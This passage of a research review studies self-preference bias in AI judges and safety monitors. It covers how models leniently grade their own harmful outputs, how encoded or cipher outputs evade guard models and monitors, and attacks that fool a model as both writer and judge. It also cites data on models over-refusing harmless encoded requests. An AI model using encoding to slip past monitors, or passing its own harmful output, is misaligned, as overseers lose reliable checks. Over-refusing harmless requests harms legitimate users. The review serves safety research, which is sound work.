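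The algebra shows why agreement cannot remove a shared error. Suppose judge k's error is c + d, where c is common to all the judges and d is its own. Moving each judge part of the way towards the average gives

$$\text{new error}_k = c + \alpha\,d_k + (1-\alpha)\,\bar d$$

where α is the share of the judge's own view that survives. The individual part shrinks towards the average, but c stays the same. For example, if three judges overrate a model by 10, 30 and 50 points, moving each halfway to the average leaves errors of 20, 30 and 40. The spread has halved, but the average error is still 30. Zhang and colleagues prove that under this simplified scheme the total error cannot grow, which leaves open that it may not shrink either.

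Majority voting has the same limit. When Pombal and colleagues replaced single judges with a panel of five from different developers, the ratio for GPT-5's failed programming tests fell from 20.2 to 4.2, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.8 to 1.3. GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so at least two other judges must also have passed each failed test that the panel passed, probably because the remaining bugs are hard to see. The panel's ratio for Gemma-3-27B was 0.41, presumably because its bugs are easy to see. On simple instructions that a program can verify, none of the reductions was statistically clear.

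Pombal and colleagues attribute the benefit of using a panel mainly to including accurate judges. Their regression does not really support this, because it predicts the average self-preference of a panel's members when they judge alone, not the self-preference of the panel's vote. That average also rises with accuracy.

### Asking about one quality at a time

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the bias by changing only the prompt. They first built a measure of bias that did not depend on human labels.

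1. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored all 2,000 answers.
2. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10.
3. Each model judged equal pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. ρ is the share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times.
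4. The model then judged equal pairs by other authors. The researchers designated one answer in each pair beforehand, and ρ₀ is the share of pairs in which the model picked that answer both times.

The bias is the difference β = ρ − ρ₀. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large Chinese model, had the highest value (0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229. Eight models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves, and three had values close to zero.

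Subtracting ρ₀ removes little more than the effect of order and indecision, although Yang and colleagues say it removes a judge's general preferences in style. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one will pick its own answer every time, so ρ is 1. The designated answer is the longer one about half the time, so ρ₀ is 0.5. The judge therefore gets a very high β of 0.5, even though its choices don't depend on who wrote each answer.

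One remedy is a prompt that asks the judge which answer is more relevant, more accurate, deeper, more logical and clearer, and only then which is better overall. A single attractive feature, such as familiar formatting, should be less likely to decide all five comparisons. In the four models tested, β fell by 31.5% on average. Much of this came from LongCat, whose β fell by 70%, while the average fall for the other three was between 10% and 19%, depending on how one reads the 31.5% figure. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes raised β slightly.

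It is unclear how the prompt worked. Yang and colleagues describe the final verdict as a majority of the five comparisons, but the published prompt asks for one letter and forbids any other text, so a model without hidden reasoning would never write out the comparisons. A lower β could also mean that judges became less consistent. If a new prompt made a random third of their verdicts change with the order of the answers, both ρ and ρ₀ would fall by a third, and so would β. The researchers report that judges could still tell very good answers from poor ones, but give no figures, and judges that can do this may still be inconsistent on near-ties.

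### Starting afresh or using another judge

Khullar and colleagues recommend grading in a fresh context, which removes the cue that the output is the model's own earlier turn. In their code tests, this made judges better at separating working patches from broken ones. The system has to process the transcript again, but the researchers found no loss of accuracy. Leaving out who wrote the output takes no extra work, and an authorship label did change scores in the story experiment by Chae and colleagues.

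The planted-error experiment gives weaker support. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a single review in the original session scored about the same as one in a fresh session, which had an F1 score of 28.6%. A second review in the original session scored clearly lower, at 21.7%, and a fresh reviewer that also saw the original request scored 23.8%. Asking for another review in the same conversation therefore seems to be a poor use of the extra call, although those reviews also differed in language from the fresh ones. Withholding the request may have helped a little, but a safety check usually needs the request to decide whether an answer is harmful.

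A fresh context does not prevent mistakes that the judge would make again, such as overlooking the bugs that GPT-5 missed in its own programs. This is the main reason to use a judge from another model family. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family for grading and keeping it out of every system under test, but warn that some bias may remain because models' training data overlap. If the only other judge available is weaker, it may miss more mistakes than the biased one did.

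### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning gave the most contradictory results. It greatly reduced harmful self-preference on the maths problems that Chen and colleagues used, but made no consistent difference to self-attribution bias in ratings of risky code.

One explanation is that reasoning helps when the judge has something to recompute. A judge asked whether a piece of code is too risky can produce more arguments, but it will probably weigh them by the same standards it applied when writing the code.

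Khullar and colleagues noticed that the bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases. They suggest that long reasoning makes the rating less like a continuation of the original action. If so, reasoning would work partly as a weak substitute for a fresh context.

If the first explanation is right, reasoning should improve risk ratings that depend on something the judge can work out, such as which files a command would delete, but should do little where the judge has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Researchers could test this by separating the two kinds of rating, which the existing test did not do.

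### Calibrating on the model's own outputs

None of these studies calibrated a judge on human-labelled examples of its own harmful outputs, although the method is straightforward. A developer would collect outputs from the model in use, have people label them, run the judge on them in the exact format the product will use, and set the threshold to give an acceptable miss rate. This corrects for leniency whatever its cause, including the extra leniency towards the judge's own outputs that a test on other models' outputs would not reveal.

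If a judge has lost the ability to tell safe outputs from harmful ones, calibration cannot restore it. Calibration also needs many labels. A judge that misses 10 of 100 harmful outputs could have a true miss rate from about 6% to 17%, and models that rarely produce harmful outputs provide few harmful examples to label.

### Which remedies researchers have tried on harm

| Remedy | What it acts on | Best evidence of an effect | Cost in accuracy | Tested on harm |
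|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synonyms | Recognisable style | 4–9% fewer wrong verdicts in four judges | From −2.8% to +5.4% | No |
| Steering vector | Internal preference for its own text | 97% of unjustified preferences reversed | 47–93% of justified ones reversed too | No |
| Fine-tuning on a panel's votes | The verdict itself | 49% of unjustified preferences reversed | 11% of justified ones reversed | No |
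| UDA | Differences between judges | Correlation with people up from 0.65 to 0.81 | May over-correct good judges | No |
| Five comparisons in one prompt | One feature swaying the whole verdict | β down 31.5% | No figures | No |
| Panel of five families | Errors the judges do not share | GPT-5's ratio down from 20.2 to 4.2 | None found | For accuracy, not self-preference |
| Fresh context | Position in the conversation | AUROC up from 0.92 to 0.99 | None found | Yes |
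| Longer reasoning | Mistakes the judge can recheck | Large gains on maths | Little or none | Yes, no consistent benefit |

Judging in a fresh context has the best evidence on harmful actions, since Khullar and colleagues tested it on insecure code, leaked documents and phishing. But the AUROC figures come from code correctness. For most of the harmful actions, they could measure only how much ratings changed between formats. They showed that a fresh context makes a judge stricter about its own actions, but not how many borderline actions it would still pass that careful people would reject.

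Second judges and panels have had mixed results on harm, but those tests measured accuracy and not self-preference.

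## What the evidence predicts for encoded outputs, and how to test it

No published study seems to have compared a model's rating of the harm in its own encoded output with an independent judge's rating of the same output. The nearest evidence comes from studies of models checking their own plain text and of judges reading encoded requests written by someone else. It supports some fairly uncertain predictions about encoded outputs.

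### Same-model harm checks on plain text

The idea of having a model screen its own answers for harm predates most research on self-preference. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2. They pasted each answer into a fresh prompt that asked whether the text was harmful, and had both models judge both sets.

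| Judge | Author of the answers | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 38% |

Each judge missed one of its own 50 harmful answers and none of the other model's. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but two misses in 100 against none in 100 could easily be chance. Llama 2 also flagged far fewer of its own harmless answers than of GPT-3.5's. This may also be self-preference, or GPT-3.5's harmless answers might have contained more material that Llama 2 would flag in any model's answers.

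The order of the prompt mattered more than authorship. When the question came before the text instead of after it, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers and 80% of GPT-3.5's. The researchers also hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, so we can't infer much about borderline answers from the high catch rates.

*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested more pairs of writer and judge. The attack prompts drew a harmful answer from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, 95% of the time. Adding any of the judges cut this to nearly zero. However, the four general-purpose judges also rejected 68% to 100% of harmless requests when the researchers added the same kind of attack text to them. Much of the protection probably came from judges rejecting anything that looked strange, and they could reject encoded text for the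 same reason.

They then designed attacks to mislead Vicuna as both writer and judge. In one version, 49% of the attacks succeeded when Vicuna checked its own answers, but only 1% did when GPT-4 checked them. GPT-4 was a stronger model and the attack was not aimed at it, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of using a different model as judge. Still, it shows that same-model checks can fail even without favouritism, because whatever fools the model as writer may also fool it as judge.

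Some models cannot tell whether they have refused. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Qwen3 labelled all or nearly all replies to harmful requests as refusals, but ChatGPT-5 labelled fewer of them that way. When the researchers edited models to refuse less, several judges counted too few refusals. A model that gets this wrong is unlikely to rate the harm in its own answer reliably, though current models are far more capable than these.

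### Judges that read encoded requests

The closest test with encoded text comes from Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They studied what happens when a malicious customer trains a model to answer harmful requests in code. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B on each of seven encodings, then compared four ways of catching the encoded requests:

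- the trained copy itself, asked whether the request was safe
- an outside model, a version of Claude Sonnet
- OpenAI's moderation filter, a small classifier for ordinary text
- a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the trained copy's internal activity instead of asking it for a verdict.

Five of the encodings were obvious at a glance, and two were harder to notice. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each method caught.

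| Method | Five obvious encodings | Harder encoding A | Harder encoding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained copy | 99.7–99.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Outside model | 100% | 45.8% | 80.7% |
| Moderation filter | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Probe | 96.8–100% | 100% | 99.3% |

These results partly support the argument for using a judge that knows the encoding. The ordinary filter was useless, and the trained copy caught more than the outside model did on the harder encodings. It did so even though it had been trained to answer harmful requests, which suggests that a model may recognise harm when asked to judge an output, even if it would not refuse the request itself.

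But the test cannot show that either model understood the requests. Youstra and colleagues told both to reject encoded messages and included no harmless encoded requests, so a judge could get a perfect score by noticing that a message was encoded, without decoding it. The probe could have used the same shortcut, because all the encoded examples it was trained on were harmful. Its high scores also may not carry over to other tasks. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that monitors of this kind caught no more harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did at the same false-alarm rate.

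Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show how much leaving out harmless requests can matter. They gave four small open models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching topics, in plain text and in an encoding that all four could read at least 88% of the time. The models refused 91% to 99% of the harmful encoded requests, so by that measure they all looked safe and nearly identical. But they also refused 30% to 99% of the harmless encoded requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests in plain text, but 99% of both when they were encoded.

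So a model can read an encoded request and still respond without regard to its content. With a second encoding, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B refused 86% of the harmful requests and only 9% of the harmless ones, while a Mistral model that could not read the encoding refused everything. These models were answering requests rather than grading outputs, but a judge might behave the same way.

### Two ways to miss an encoded output

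A judge can miss harm in an encoded output because it fails to decode the text, or because it decodes the text and passes it anyway. Let d be the share of harmful outputs that the judge decodes, and p the share of those that it then passes as safe. If the judge also passes everything it cannot decode, its miss rate is

$$M = (1 - d) + d\,p$$

In an invented example, the generator decodes 95% of its own harmful outputs but leniently passes 20% of those it decodes. An outside judge decodes only 60% of the same outputs but passes 5% of those it decodes. In a third arrangement, the generator writes out the plain text and the outside judge rates it.

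| Arrangement | Not decoded | Decoded, then passed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator judges its own output | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Outside judge reads the encoded output | 0.40 | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Generator decodes, outside judge rates | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 | about 0.10 |

With these numbers, the generator is four times as lenient as the outside judge but still misses fewer harmful outputs, because the outside judge fails to decode so many of them. A judge's catch rate is d(1 − p), where d is the share of harmful outputs it decodes and p is the share of those it passes. This rate is 0.76 for the generator and 0.57 for the outside judge. The outside judge would catch more than the generator if it could decode more than 80% of the outputs, or if the generator passed more than 40% of what it decoded. A strong model from another developer, given the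 same conversation, might well decode more than 80%.

The order can also change if the judges block text they cannot read. Let u be the share of undecoded outputs that a judge passes, so that

$$M = (1 - d)\,u + d\,p$$

If u is the same for both judges, the outside judge misses fewer harmful outputs than the generator when u is below about 0.46. At u = 0, the outside judge misses 3% and the generator misses 19%. But the outside judge would then also block 40% of harmless encoded outputs, assuming it finds them equally hard to read. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many people have a legitimate reason to use the encoding.

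The third arrangement looks best because it combines the generator's ability to decode with the outside judge's stricter standards, but it only works if the transcript is faithful. A generator might leave out the harmful part because it declines to repeat it, or soften the wording without intent to mislead. If 10% of transcripts hide the harm completely, the miss rate rises from about 10% to 19%. If about 16% do, the arrangement is no better than letting the generator judge itself. Anyone who knows the encoding can check a transcript by re-encoding it and comparing the result with the original output. Decoding with an ordinary program is better still, because it doesn't rely on the generator.

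Some evidence suggests that decoding first works. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites DecipherGuard, which repairs much of the failure of ordinary guard models on encoded text by decoding prompts before classifying them. The paper also tries to measure the two kinds of miss separately in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. These guards return only a verdict, so the researchers trained a probe on plain text to detect harmful content from a guard's internal activity, then applied it to 19 encodings.

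On one encoding, the two guards appeared to represent the harmful content but still passed the prompt in 8 and 7 cases out of 100. More safety training might reduce such misses, but training a guard to give better verdicts would not help it with text it cannot read. On the true ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 prompts in 100. This looks like a failure to decode, but the researchers could not measure decoding there and leave the question open.

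The first analysis had suggested a much stronger result, that Llama Guard represented the harm in 77% of prompts in one encoding but blocked none of them. However, the model that Llama Guard is built on cannot decode that encoding at all, so the probe had apparently picked up surface features of the text instead of its meaning. With a standard significance test, decoding seemed measurable on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. Stricter controls reduced these counts to 3 and 4.

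The value of p can also vary a lot between judges for reasons unrelated to authorship. In Keeman and Keeman's mental-health study, Claude marked 30.8% of the responses to users in crisis as failures, while Gemini marked 9.7% of the same responses as failures. A developer who picks a judge for its ability to decode could end up with a very lenient one, and testing only for self-preference would not reveal this.

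### What each cause of bias predicts

If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, the bias should weaken when the encoding hides the style. Encoding may remove punctuation and layout, and it hides the choice of words until the judge decodes the text. A judge that decodes well could still recognise its own phrasing, and the conversation may reveal who wrote the output anyway. It is not clear that knowing the author would matter much, though. When Ansari and colleagues told judges which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell by about 8%.

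Familiarity predicts something slightly different, because it depends on which text the judge finds predictable. Suppose an encoding is one-to-one, and the judge knows that it is in use and reads it perfectly. The encoded text e(x) is then exactly as probable to the judge as the plain text x:

$$P(e(x)) = P(x), \qquad \text{perplexity} = P^{-1/n}$$

where n is the number of tokens. Encoded text usually takes more tokens, so the same total surprise is spread more thinly. If the judge's own plain text has a perplexity of 2 and another model's has 4, and encoding triples the number of tokens, the values become about 1.26 and 1.59. The gap is smaller but in the same direction. To a judge that cannot read the encoding, both texts are about equally surprising, and the gap mostly disappears.

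A preference for familiar text should grow as the judge gets better at decoding, and should return in full if the judge writes out the plain text before rating it. Since *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges favoured familiar text from any author, a model trained on an encoding might also be lenient towards everything in that encoding. Comparing its own outputs with other models' encoded outputs would not reveal this leniency.

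Placing an output in the model's own turn should still matter, because encoding does not change the text's position. However, Khullar and colleagues found the largest shift for actions the model had produced itself, so the shift may depend partly on recognising the content. If encoding prevents this recognition, the shift might shrink towards the smaller one they found for actions from other sources.

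A separate cause of leniency, and probably the most important, is that the model overlooked the harm while writing. Encoding the answer or moving it to a fresh context would not reliably correct that mistake, so leniency from this cause should be about the same in plain and encoded text, wherever the output appears, as long as the judge can read it.

There is evidence that models sometimes notice such harm when asked. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested models on ordinary tasks involving harmful material supplied by the user. When models were told to check the material first, the rate of harmful responses fell below 5% for several of them, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Without that instruction, these models had apparently done the task without considering what the material was. A separate check would catch that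 kind of oversight, but probably not harmful content that the model judges acceptable.

An outside judge may overlook the same things as the generator. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) attributes much of the overlap between what monitors catch and what models refuse to both judging harm partly by surface wording. Monitors add least on the outputs that most need checking, which are those the model did not refuse to write. In the invented example, the outside judge's 5% might therefore be too optimistic for the harmful outputs that a well-trained generator produces.

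### An experiment to separate the causes

A direct test could cross three factors: whether the judge or another model wrote the output, whether it appears in the judge's own turn or in a fresh context, and whether it is plain or encoded. This gives eight conditions. It could work as follows:

1. Two models from different developers, both able to use the chosen encoding, answer the same harmful, borderline and harmless requests. They write half of their answers in plain text and half in the encoding. A program then converts each answer into the other form, so that every answer exists in both.
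2. At least three people rate the harm in the plain text of each answer without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers keep the individual ratings, because disagreement shows which outputs are borderline.
3. Each model judges every answer in all four formats: plain or encoded, in a fresh context or in its own previous turn. For the other model's answers, the researchers insert the text into the judge's turn. A third model that wrote none of the answers judges them in a fresh context.
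4. In a separate call, each judge writes out the plain text of every encoded answer, and a program compares the result with the known text.

If each of the two models both writes and judges answers, differences in judge severity and answer quality cancel out, as in the crossed comparison described earlier. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, makes a similar correction by subtracting the other judges' assessments of a judge's outputs. It also gives a reason to use unrelated models, since GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a sibling model second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth.

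The prompts should not tell judges to reject encoded text, and the harmless answers need the same encoding as the harmful ones. Otherwise a judge that blocks everything encoded would look excellent. Researchers should also present some plain text with the instructions they use for encoded text. In the refusal experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the surrounding instructions rather than the encoding caused most of the loss of discrimination in two of the four models.

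Human labels are worth the expense here. When the same researchers tried an automatic judge, it labeled 61% to 70% of answers to harmless plain-text requests as successful attacks.

Each cause should leave a different pattern in the results:

| Cause | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Extra leniency towards own outputs shrinks under encoding, and is strongest for outputs the judge identifies as its own |
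| Familiarity | Leniency follows predictability, including for the other model's outputs |
| Position in the conversation | The same output gets a lower risk rating in the judge's own turn, plain or encoded |
| Harm overlooked when writing | The author misses harm in its own outputs in every format, and the other model catches it |

To test the first two patterns, the researchers would also have to ask each judge which outputs it had written and measure how predictable each text was to it. They can measure predictability directly only in models whose token probabilities are available. Recognition could still contribute to the last pattern. If the model that wrote the output treats its own mistakes and the other model's similar mistakes alike, a shared misjudgement is the better explanation.

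### Measuring whether the judge decoded the text

The separate decoding call is necessary because writing out the text before giving a verdict could change the verdict. However, a judge may decode text when told to but not when asked only about safety, so the decoding score is only an upper limit on what it decoded while grading. A judge may also refuse to write out harmful text, which would look like a failure to decode. Testing decoding on harmless answers of similar length and vocabulary would show whether this is happening.

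A judge may transcribe an encoded output correctly without understanding the danger, and if it blocks that output for the wrong reason, it may pass the next harmful one. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that read images, uses two separate calls to score whether a response recognised the hazard and whether it refused. It labels a refusal without any sign of recognition "blind". The encoded experiment could make a similar distinction by asking judges for a one-sentence reason and checking whether the reason includes the actual harm.

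Comparing p between judges is fairer on the outputs that both judges decoded. If the outside judge decodes only the easiest-to-read 60% of outputs, and these contain the most obvious harm, its pass rate will look better than it is.

### How many outputs the experiment needs

To tell two miss rates apart with separate sets of outputs, the approximate number of harmful outputs needed in each condition is

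$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For miss rates of 5% and 10%, n is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430.

Comparisons between formats need fewer harmful outputs, since the judge rates the same output in both. If moving an output into the judge's own turn only turns catches into misses, about 155 would be enough to detect the same difference. If it also turns some misses into catches, the number rises towards 430. Comparisons between authors need the full 430 because they use different outputs.

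Some of the most interesting questions need larger samples. Suppose a judge misses 10% of its own harmful outputs when they are encoded, but only 5% in each of the other three combinations of author and encoding. Showing that encoding made self-preference worse would take about 730 harmful outputs per combination, if each combination used separate outputs. If a judge decodes only 60% of the outputs, measuring its leniency on decoded text with the original precision requires starting with about 720 outputs.

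Collecting that many answers may be the hardest part. With 430 harmful answers from each author and as many harmless ones, having three raters per answer would require over 5,000 ratings. Well-trained models also rarely write seriously harmful answers. Researchers could use models with weakened safeguards, but those models might also be more lenient judges. Borderline outputs are easier to obtain, and most of these causes would probably have their largest effect on them. However, they need more raters because they have no single correct label to compare with.

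A developer who only wants to choose a safeguard could run a much smaller test. For the generator's encoded outputs, it would compare the generator's verdicts in a fresh context with an outside judge's verdicts on the decoded text. If the true miss rates were close to the 24% and 10% in the invented example, about 110 harmful outputs in each arm would be enough to detect the difference.
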